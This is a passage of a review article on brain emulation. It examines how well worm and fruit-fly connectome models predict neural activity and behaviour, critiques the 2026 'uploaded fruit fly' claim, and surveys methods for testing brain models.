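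One possible explanation is that the connections were right but their strengths and signs were wrong. To test this, the researchers kept the wiring and adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their measurements as well as possible. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggests that the model was missing something besides the correct strengths and signs.

Signalling outside the synapses is part of what was missing. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and certain other chemicals. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses shrank or disappeared in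 the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside the synapses, some of them in under a second.

The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and about how neurons respond to input, and errors in those assumptions would add to the mismatch. The animals were not entirely normal either, because the researchers held them still during recording and the genetic changes needed for the experiment slowed the strain to less than a fifth of the usual speed.

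Even so, Randi and colleagues found that the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in other, unstimulated worms better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did. A worm model therefore gains a lot from perturbation data, even when its wiring is complete.

### A second network in the worm

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft map of the routes that neuropeptides could take between neurons. The map links one neuron to another if the first makes a neuropeptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and the two are close enough for the neuropeptide to travel between them.

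The worm's 302 neurons could form about 91,000 one-way links (302 × 301). Synapses make up about 2.5% of these. Neuropeptides make up 34% if they reach only neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle, and 44% if they can travel further within the same region of the body. Only about 5% of the short-range neuropeptide links join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. One pair of neurons, called CAN, has no chemical synapses, so a synaptic map would show it as isolated, but it has many incoming and outgoing neuropeptide links.

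This map shows possible signals, but not how strong they are in a living worm or when they occur. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred the links from gene activity and from tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors. Some links probably do very little. Others may be complicated, since two of the worm's cell types share 18 pairings of neuropeptide and receptor. A modeller who includes this network adds roughly 31,000 links to about 2,300, and has measured strengths for few of them.

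Researchers are beginning to test models against Randi and colleagues' data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Stimulating its simulated neurons one at a time produces a map that researchers can compare with the measured one. Without any stimulus, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement, a bias also found in earlier work on the worm. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 simulation study, sorted neurons into groups that differed meaningfully from those in the measured signalling network. The comparison is rough because the two sets of neurons did not match exactly. The simulation also left out signalling outside synapses, which the measurements include.

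### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure what each neuron does instead of calculating it from ion channels and synapses. For each of the 302 neurons, they want a function that takes the recent activity of the other cells and the animal's internal state and gives the neuron's output. The function would cover the effects of other cells through any mechanism, including neuropeptides as well as synapses. Modellers would then connect the functions to one another and to a simulated body.

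To collect the data, researchers would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so an average worm would have about two such neurons. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms under a microscope and flash a light at them. A colour code built into the worms' genes would identify each cell. One set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year. Researchers could pool the results because every worm has the same 302 neurons, although the wiring varies somewhat between worms.

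At those rates, each neuron would be light-sensitive in about 330 worms a year (50,000/150), which should be enough to measure its effect on the others. Combinations would be harder to measure, because any particular pair of neurons would be light-sensitive together in only about two worms (50,000/150²), and any particular trio in almost none. One set-up would probably miss cases where a neuron's response to three inputs together can't be predicted from its response to each one alone. More set-ups, or worms with more light-sensitive neurons, would help.

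The plan's standard for success is that a group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, with values drawn from the measured range, should react to any stimulus as a group of real worms would and vary as much as real worms do. The behaviours include crawling, turning, feeding, egg-laying and mating, but not learning, which takes longer than the recordings last. Meeting this standard would produce an emulation of a typical worm at the level of whole neurons, rather than a copy of any one animal.

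### Turning the fly's wiring into a running model

The 2024 fly map, FlyWire, covers the brain of one adult female, and its first version took 33 person-years to proofread. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the map to build a model of 127,400 neurons with almost no fitting.

They began by counting the synapses from each neuron j to each neuron i. Call this number n_ij. Software had predicted from the microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and this determined whether its connections were excitatory (+) or inhibitory (−). The strength of a connection was then

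w_ij = ± n_ij × W_syn

where W_syn is the effect of one synapse. It has the same value, 0.275 millivolts, throughout the brain.

Every neuron is an integrate-and-fire unit whose input fades over time:

τ_m dv_i/dt = −(v_i − V_rest) + g_i

τ_s dg_i/dt = −g_i

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage and g_i is its total synaptic input. When neuron j fires, g_i changes by w_ij after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. All the neurons have the same resting voltage (−52 millivolts), threshold (−45 millivolts), τ_m (20 milliseconds) and τ_s (5 milliseconds). These values came from earlier recordings and models of flies.

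With these numbers, the input fades faster than the membrane responds, so the voltage rises by at most about 16% of the jump in g_i, or about 0.04 millivolts for one synapse. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act at once, or if smaller inputs arrive in quick succession.

W_syn was the only value Shiu and colleagues had to choose. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they set it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Their results held up when they changed the value by 30%.

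In each experiment, the researchers made chosen sensory neurons fire at a given rate and noted which other neurons fired. The model's neurons are silent without input, so there was no background activity. At the highest rate, the sugar neurons activated 455 others. They made MN9 fire in every simulation when the connection strengths were correct, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers randomly shuffled those strengths. The model's success at feeding therefore depended on the fly's own wiring.

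### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. Most were yes-or-no predictions about particular neurons, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar, whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis, or whether silencing it makes the fly less likely to drink. They did not expect the model to predict the neurons' firing rates accurately. The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces.

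The largest group of predictions concerned 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The researchers used light to activate each type in living flies and checked whether the proboscis extended.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been correct for 92, or 87%. The model predicted an extension for 11 types and was correct for 10 of them, which is more impressive. Excluding this experiment, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

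Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron, Ir94e, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very concentrated, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit that controls grooming of the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Based on synapse counts alone, both groups should activate the cell. The model predicted that only the first would activate it strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also activates neurons that inhibit the cell.

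Two of the model's errors probably come from features of real neurons that it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the simulated one. Phantom probably silences another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit to act. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no activity to suppress. The model also failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea is needed for feeding. Disrupting neuropeptide production in Usnea had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cell, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

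Later work suggests that the results depend partly on choices about how to use the map. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) rebuilt the model from a newer version of FlyWire, changed the rule for weak connections and reversed the signs of 44 neurons. This version fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues, partly reproduced 3, and failed on 2. The study also made the model learn about odours, but did so by adding components that came from neither the connectome nor the original model.

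### Training the fly's visual system

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same values. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues let the values differ between cell types and found them by training the network on a task. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these neurons don't fire spikes, so the model follows their voltage instead:

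τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + Σ_j ± α N_ij max(0, V_j) + light

N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and the sign depends on whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory. The light term applies only to the cells that detect light. The unknowns are τ and V_rest, which all neurons of one type share, and α, the strength of one synapse, which is the same for every connection between two given types. There are 734 unknowns in total, about 600 of them synapse strengths. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million.

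The researchers showed the network scenes from an animated film and trained it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small second network produced the estimate from the activity of the model's neurons at a single moment, so only the wired network could detect motion. Training adjusted the 734 values to reduce the errors. The researchers did not use any recordings from flies for training, so they could keep them all for testing.

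They trained 50 models in this way and compared the best ten with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Other researchers had already established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The typical response across the ten models was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Training mattered mainly for predicting responses to the direction of motion, since a network with random values in place of trained ones still predicted preferences for light or dark well.

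Training did not determine every value in the models. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Some of the 50 models had this preference (average task error 5.297), others preferred downward motion (5.316), and others had no preference (5.357). Models that got the direction backwards therefore performed less than half a per cent worse on average. Measuring the real cell's preference resolved much of the ambiguity, because in the models that matched it, two of the cells that feed the T4 cell also had the right preferences for light or dark.

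The circuit was unusually well suited to this method. It repeats the same pattern across the eye, which let the researchers reuse one set of values in 721 places. They also had a good idea of what the circuit is for, and other researchers had already recorded from many of its cells. Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial networks trained to recognise digits, where it worked much better with sparse wiring. Using the wiring but not the connection strengths, they predicted activity that had a correlation of 0.85 with the true activity when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Real brains are sparsely wired, which is encouraging, but for much of the brain nobody can yet state the task precisely enough to train a model on it.

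### What the 2026 maps add

Shiu and colleagues studied feeding partly because FlyWire contains the whole feeding circuit, from taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis. Most other actions require the brain to send commands to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which FlyWire does not include.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, published in *Cell* in September 2026, presents a map that includes both parts. The map covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types in one male fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the project. Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, said in an article by Janelia, the American research campus that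 also led the project, that the map "lets us get from eyes to legs in one go".

The male map also lets researchers compare a second fly with the first. Januszewski and Jain (2026) say in *A connectomics milestone* that where male and female brains are alike, researchers can begin to see how much individual flies vary. About 12% of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently from the female's. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord, called BANC, also appeared in 2026. The new maps have already led to attention-grabbing demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games, but more careful tests give a better idea of what the wiring can do.

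In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the male map and BANC, the female map, in simulated bodies, using the same type of model neuron as Shiu and colleagues. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis in every run. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons acted against the push, though more weakly in the female. In the male, a dark disc growing on one side triggered the signal for take-off.

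Neither fly could stand or walk, and both tipped over even with all six legs on the ground. In a simpler type of model that represents firing rates instead of spikes, the circuits for individual legs produced a rhythm, but the legs did not coordinate. In free flight, the simulated flies tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. To make them walk or fly, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the wired network could steer. The failures don't show exactly what was missing. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may be a poor guide to strength, that the model lacks neuromodulators, learning and most gap junctions, or that the simulated body moves differently from a real one.

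Using a second map also exposed a weakness in the single global constant. The male map contains about 124 million synapses and BANC about 42 million, although they have similar numbers of neurons. Much of that gap probably comes from how the two projects detected and counted synapses. Muñoz Arias had to reduce W_syn from 0.275 millivolts for BANC to 0.18 millivolts for the male map to keep the response to sugar selective. Such differences can affect trained models too. Yad and Nabila report in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) that, in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, differences between reconstructions rival those between individual flies and break trained models.

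### How far the fly results reach

The fly results show that a connectome can be useful before anyone has measured the values of each neuron and synapse, contrary to a strong version of the measurement objection. Shiu and colleagues measured none of those values and used the same ones for every neuron, yet their model predicted which cells drive feeding and grooming. Lappalainen and colleagues needed only 734 fitted values to model over 45,000 neurons.

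The worm results look much worse, but the two sets of results come from different tests. Randi and colleagues scored predictions of response size for every pair of neurons they could measure across the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly scored yes-or-no predictions in two circuits that run fairly directly from the senses to movement. The worm's wiring had some predictive value on a looser test, since pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Nobody has stimulated the fly's neurons one by one while recording the rest of its brain, so the fly models haven't had as demanding a test as the worm's. The worm also relies heavily on neuropeptides, which diffuse easily through such a small body, and this may make its responses harder to predict from wiring.

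Both fly models also benefited from wiring that is much the same in every fly. Muñoz Arias tested how much the fine detail matters by shuffling connections among neurons of the same type, which changed each neuron's partners but kept the same types connected. In the male, sugar drove MN9 at 51 spikes a second with the real wiring and at 51 to 54 with the shuffled versions. Shuffling the synapse counts instead almost silenced MN9. The feeding response therefore depends on which types connect and how strongly, but hardly at all on which individual cells connect. The leg reflex depended on finer detail, at least in the tests that could detect a difference.

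Most of the experiments that confirmed the models used different flies from the one that supplied the wiring, so a model can pass these tests by capturing what flies have in common. To emulate a particular fly, it would also have to capture what that fly had learned, and neither Shiu and colleagues' model nor Lappalainen and colleagues' includes synapses that change with experience. A model of a typical mammal's cortex would leave out far more, because learning shapes much of how the cortex functions.

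Data for testing a model of one individual are starting to appear. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released a preliminary dataset of wiring and activity from the whole brain of a single larval zebrafish.

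## Why a brain model is hard to test

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Next to it, dots arranged like a fly's brain light up. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The video could not establish either claim, and most of the reasons would apply to a video of any brain model.

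### How the virtual fly worked

Eon assembled the fly from parts that were already published. The brain was an integrate-and-fire model whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now heads engineering at Eon. Lappalainen and colleagues' model supplied activity for the visual system. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It comes with controllers, programs that move the legs in a realistic walk.

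Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop of four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, and software activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons that Eon picked by hand. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, another group starts grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
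4. The controllers move the body for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

In a living fly, over 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain down to the nerve cord. About 15,000 neurons there turn the commands into leg movements, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique of the upload claim. Eon's fly had no nerve cord. Its brain model selected from a short list of actions, and the controllers carried them out.

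### Why a short script could have made the video

Someone could replace the brain model with a script: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the resulting video would look much the same. Steering would need one more rule: turn towards the stronger taste. The controllers produce the realistic leg movements either way.

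The controllers can also hide a brain model's mistakes. If oDN1 should fire 50 times a second but the model makes it fire 20 or 90 times, the virtual fly would walk too slowly or too fast, but each step would still look right. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the body to a filter that smooths out errors. It adds that the scene may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. The glowing dots are no better as evidence, because they came from the visual model, whose activity Eon calls "decorative" for now since it has little influence on what the fly does.

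Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that realistic walking can prove little about a brain model. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Eon instead chose its connections by hand and used existing controllers, but in both cases the part that produced the walking was outside the brain model.

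Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the worm experiment suggests a useful control, which is to give the body a randomly connected brain and see whether it behaves the same way. Such a control might partly favour Eon. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their original, bodiless model, sugar almost never activated MN9, so whether the virtual fly feeds probably depends on real wiring. But that evidence is older than the video, and Eon's post reports no such comparison for the fly with a body.

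Forward walking may have depended much less on the wiring. Eon had not released the code for its demonstration, so *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes an attempt to rebuild part of it from an earlier version of the brain model. The rebuilt code was directly stimulating P9, a type of neuron that makes flies walk forward, although the fly at first seemed to be walking towards sugar of its own accord. Eon's finished version may have worked differently, since its post names oDN1 instead of P9.

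### Eon's caveats and its defence

Eon's technical post was far more careful than its announcement. In it, the company acknowledges that the model lacks learning, hormones and most internal states, such as hunger, and that a 15-millisecond cycle may be too slow for some behaviours. It describes the links between neurons and movements as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". The simulated fly has only a handful of behaviours, and Eon had not yet given the body an escape response. The company warns against treating the results as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

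Eon compares its few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which are enough to predict the car's movement without simulating the engine. This approach is reasonable for building a virtual fly but poor for testing a brain model, because watching a car reveals little about how the driver's brain works.

Eon does not explain the "91% behavior accuracy" in its post either. The figure matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' original model's predictions that were correct. In an earlier announcement, reposted by Human Progress, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross gave 95% for "motor behavior", which matches the original model's score in the proboscis experiment. If these are the sources, neither number measures the virtual fly's behaviour. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said Eon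 should compare the virtual fly's behaviour with real data, using clearly defined measures.

Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge put the criticisms to him, saying that he didn't think of uploading as "a binary concept" and that it had different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, on this view, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial upload before Eon added a body, as was any other model that uses real wiring. The word "upload" would then no longer distinguish a copy of an animal from a rough model of one.

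Andregg has a point, since Sandberg and Bostrom also rank levels of success. But a scale is useful only if each level has a test, and Andregg did not offer one. Shiu told The Transmitter that he might prefer to call the fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". Eon says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is.

### Flies that play video games

The map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord prompted new demonstrations in September 2026. In one, the software engineer Alex Wormuth connected the map to the shooting game Doom. According to his description, quoted in Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, software converts neural activity into game controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. Another developer used the map to play Super Mario 64, and her video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly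 bumping into walls.

Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concluded that most of those he could check do not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. In another demonstration, a virtual fly played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time with music. The demonstration's creator said that the system was overtrained on one track and did not work on others. The system made little use of what the fly saw, so it may mostly have memorised when to move.

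In other projects, developers trained a flexible program to interpret the connectome's output, or used training to adjust the connections themselves. Either method can produce skilled play with any original wiring, so Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in such projects. A developer could test whether the wiring matters by shuffling it and retraining. If the shuffled version played just as well, the fly's particular wiring would have contributed nothing.

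Skill at a game is also the wrong goal for an emulation. A faithful copy of a fly would presumably be terrible at Doom.

### How much a passed test proves

Passing a test is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed. In terms of odds,

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | unfaithful)

Here P(pass | faithful) is the probability that a faithful model passes, and P(pass | unfaithful) is the probability that an unfaithful one does. If these are 95% and 90%, passing multiplies the odds that the model is faithful by only 1.06. If P(pass | unfaithful) were 5% instead, passing would multiply the odds by 19.

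Eon's video is a weak test of a brain model, because a script or a worm's nervous system might also have passed it. Shiu and colleagues' surprising prediction about the Ir94e taste neurons was a stronger test, because a model without the right wiring would have been less likely to get it right.

Comparing a model's internal activity with a brain's is the obvious way to make tests harder to pass, and an emulation has to match that activity anyway, but the comparison has problems of its own.

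### What one extra spike can do

Even a perfect copy of a brain would not fire the same spikes as the original for long. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a living rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those spikes had the same effect and nothing limited the process, there would be 28³, or about 22,000, extra spikes after three rounds. In a real brain, inhibition limits the total, but the pattern of spikes still changes.

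Chance events, such as the release of a packet of neurotransmitter, constantly add and remove spikes. Even a perfect copy of a brain would therefore fail a test that required it to match the original spike for spike. Testers have to compare statistics instead, such as how often a neuron fires and how much its firing varies.

Suppose a neuron fires 12, 9, 15, 11 and 13 times on five presentations of the same image, an average of 12. A model neuron that fires 30 times on every presentation is clearly wrong. One that fires 12 times on every presentation has the right average but is also wrong, because it lacks the real neuron's variability.

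It is less clear how much detail the statistics should include. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in its firing rate, in which case the exact timing of spikes would matter little. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) found much more precision in one layer of the same region in mice. The experimenters tracked exactly when the whiskers touched an object, and over 70% of the spikes came within periods lasting milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Some of what looks like noise may therefore come from stimuli or movements that experimenters did not track, and a model of these cells should have to match the timing of their spikes.

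Small disturbances can also carry information. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, researchers used light to add spikes to single neurons in awake mice. The effect spread rapidly through the surrounding network, but the researchers could still tell from the response which neuron they had stimulated. A model could match every neuron's average firing rate and still respond wrongly to such a disturbance, so tests should compare the model with the brain on responses to added spikes as well as on ordinary activity.

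### Choosing between models when the answer is known

Researchers often rank artificial networks by how well they predict activity in the visual cortex. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compared many networks with recordings from monkeys. The networks had very different designs, but their scores were almost the same in three of the four visual areas, with a standard deviation under 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

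Han and colleagues tested whether the networks were equally good or the scores didn't reflect their differences. They used an artificial network of known design in place of the monkey's brain and compared it with six candidates. One candidate had the same design, though in nearly every case its training had started from different random values. A reliable method should have given that candidate the highest score.

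They tested two standard methods. The first, linear regression, predicts each unit in the target network from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. The score is the typical correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The second, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether the two networks treat the same images as similar:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two networks' responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the responses are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

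Linear regression usually identified the right design, but it identified the wrong one for several layers in three of the networks. For example, it identified ResNet18 as CORnet-S. CORnet-S has feedback connections and ResNet18 does not, so a neuroscientist who made the same mistake about a brain would conclude that it used feedback when it did not. CKA identified the right design for every target, though some wrong candidates scored almost as high.

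Han and colleagues found the methods less successful at the broader task of distinguishing networks based on convolution, which apply the same small filters all over an image, from those based on attention, which relate each part of an image to all the others. They used 12 networks of one kind and 14 of the other, none identical to the target. The two kinds' scores did not differ significantly in 15 of the layers tested with CKA and 10 of those tested with linear regression.

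Real brains would be harder to identify, since these targets had no noise and, in the first experiment, the right design was among the candidates. More data would help, as Han and colleagues found that the right design stood out more clearly when they used natural images and when they recorded every unit instead of a sample of 3,000. But AlexNet, a network nobody thinks has the same design as the brain, predicted the monkey's brain activity about as well as it predicted the activity of another AlexNet. They suggest that such scores may be close to their maximum.

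This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to infer a brain's design from its activity. It matters less for emulation, because a connectome provides the wiring separately, and Han and colleagues recommend checking a model's anatomy independently. Synapse strengths and neuron properties remain a problem, since two models with the same wiring can differ in both and still get similar scores.

### A microprocessor as a test subject

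*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

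"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Each of these transistors helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that one game happened to need.

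Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly related to brightness. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence which others found some real connections and missed others. None of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

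The chip offers some support for Sandberg and Bostrom, because its simulation ran perfectly from a wiring map and nobody needed the neuroscientific analyses to build it. But the simulation's builders knew exactly what a transistor does, and all the transistors were of one type. Neurons come in many types, and researchers often have to guess their properties. When a brain model goes wrong, its builders must find out which guess caused the error, and their tools for doing so include the analyses that failed on the chip.

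The games console chip also shows that matching a brain's statistics can be weak evidence for a brain model, because the chip matches some of them too. Jonas and Kording found that pairs of its transistors had only weakly related activity while larger groups were strongly coordinated, as often happens with neurons. The chip's average activity also had rhythms like those in brain recordings.

### Predicting activity that the model has not seen

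The largest public test of this kind is ZAPBench, from Google and its academic partners. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, built it from their two-hour recording of over 70,000 zebrafish neurons, during which the fish saw nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of activity and has to predict the next half minute. For each step h into the future, the score is the average error over all N neurons and all the starting times in the test set T:

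MAE(h) = (1 / (|T| N)) Σ_t Σ_n |predicted activity − recorded activity|

|T| is the number of starting times. Modellers can train on 70% of the recording from each of eight kinds of scene, and Lueckmann and colleagues keep 20% for the final test. They also hold back the ninth kind entirely. This should expose a model that has merely memorised its training data, as the Beat Saber system may have done.

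The early results show how well a model can predict neural activity without copying a brain. One simple method predicts each neuron's activity by looking up its average response to the same moment of a repeated scene. When models had 4 seconds of activity and had to predict half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat this method. With 4 minutes of activity, a model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as one that processed video of the entire brain. The first of these two models can't be an emulation, however accurate its forecasts are, because its neurons don't affect each other.

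AI systems have since written competitive forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one that beat every earlier method except at predicting a single step ahead. *Aster* (2026) describes another system, which matched the best human-designed model on that task, with an error of 0.0182, using 190 times less computing power. Nobody knows how much better a forecast could be, because some of the brain's activity is random.

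The error score can also favour an unrealistic model when neural activity is random. Suppose a neuron has a value of 1 (active) at a random 40% of time steps and 0 at the rest. A model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.4. A model that is active at its own random 40% of steps behaves much more like the neuron, but its average error is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Lueckmann and colleagues recognise the score's limits and suggest also measuring whether the predicted activity has realistic statistics.

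### Predicting what happens after an intervention

Perturbing neurons can reveal that a model predicts activity well but misidentifies its causes. Suppose neuron C excites both A and B, but its signal reaches A one step earlier. A model could predict B's firing perfectly by assuming that A excites B. If an experimenter silenced A, the model would predict that B stops firing, but B would keep firing because C still excites it.

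Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to measure systematically how strongly each neuron influences the others and to map the results in what they call an "effectome". Randi and colleagues' experiments on the worm have come closest to this so far.

Critics object that nobody could test every combination of a brain's components, since even a fly's brain contains about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons. A random sample can still be enough to estimate how often a model is right. If the model correctly predicts the effects of 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen interventions, its success rate across all such interventions is very likely between 93% and 97%. Testers would still need to compare this with the score for always guessing "no effect", and a sample could miss rare but important failures. The result would also apply only to the conditions tested, so it might not cover a sleeping animal or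 one on a drug.

### Practising on artificial brains

When a model of a real brain makes a wrong prediction, researchers often can't tell whether the data, the method or the equations were at fault. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a planned Brain Emulation Challenge that would make the fault easier to find. The foundation generates artificial brains whose neurons and connections it knows exactly, along with the kinds of data that researchers might collect from them. Entrants would try to reconstruct each brain from the data, and the organisers would compare the reconstructions with the originals. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated zebrafish.

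Failure in such a trial would be more informative than success. A method that can't recover an artificial brain from clean data is unlikely to succeed with a real one, but a method that can may rely on an assumption, perhaps about how synapses work, that its designers share with the organisers but that is false of real brains. The foundation says it does not intend artificial brains to replace biological data. As of December 2025, it said nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

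### Checking the parts, and checking the individual

Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a minimal brain emulation cover a model's contents, such as its wiring, cell types and neuromodulators. They would rule out a script, and also Eon's fly, which has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change. Shiu, whose company made the fly, is a co-author of the report that sets these criteria. A model could have all the required parts but with the wrong values, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measurement. They also propose rating what a model does, including whether it copes with unfamiliar situations and can learn over seconds, days or years.

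A model might pass all these tests as a typical fly without being a copy of any particular one. To check for a copy, researchers could train a fly to avoid an odour before scanning its brain. The emulation should then avoid the odour too, and an emulation of an untrained fly should not. Researchers do not yet know whether a scan contains enough information for this. The Carboncopies Foundation helps run a contest with a $100,000 prize for the first team to read a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. Nobody had won it by the end of 2025.

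Until a model has passed tests like these, it provides very little evidence about a copied mind. Andregg first wrote that nobody knew what the virtual fly experienced, then told The Verge that his team thinks it is "conscious in a limited sense" and can smell, see and taste. The fly's behaviour isn't evidence of consciousness, because a script could behave in much the same way. Its internal activity might be evidence if consciousness depends on how a brain's parts interact, but Eon has not shown that the activity matches a living fly's. Even thorough testing might not settle whether an emulation is conscious. The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants emulation to succeed, worries about producing a copy that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and none of the tests described here could rule that out.

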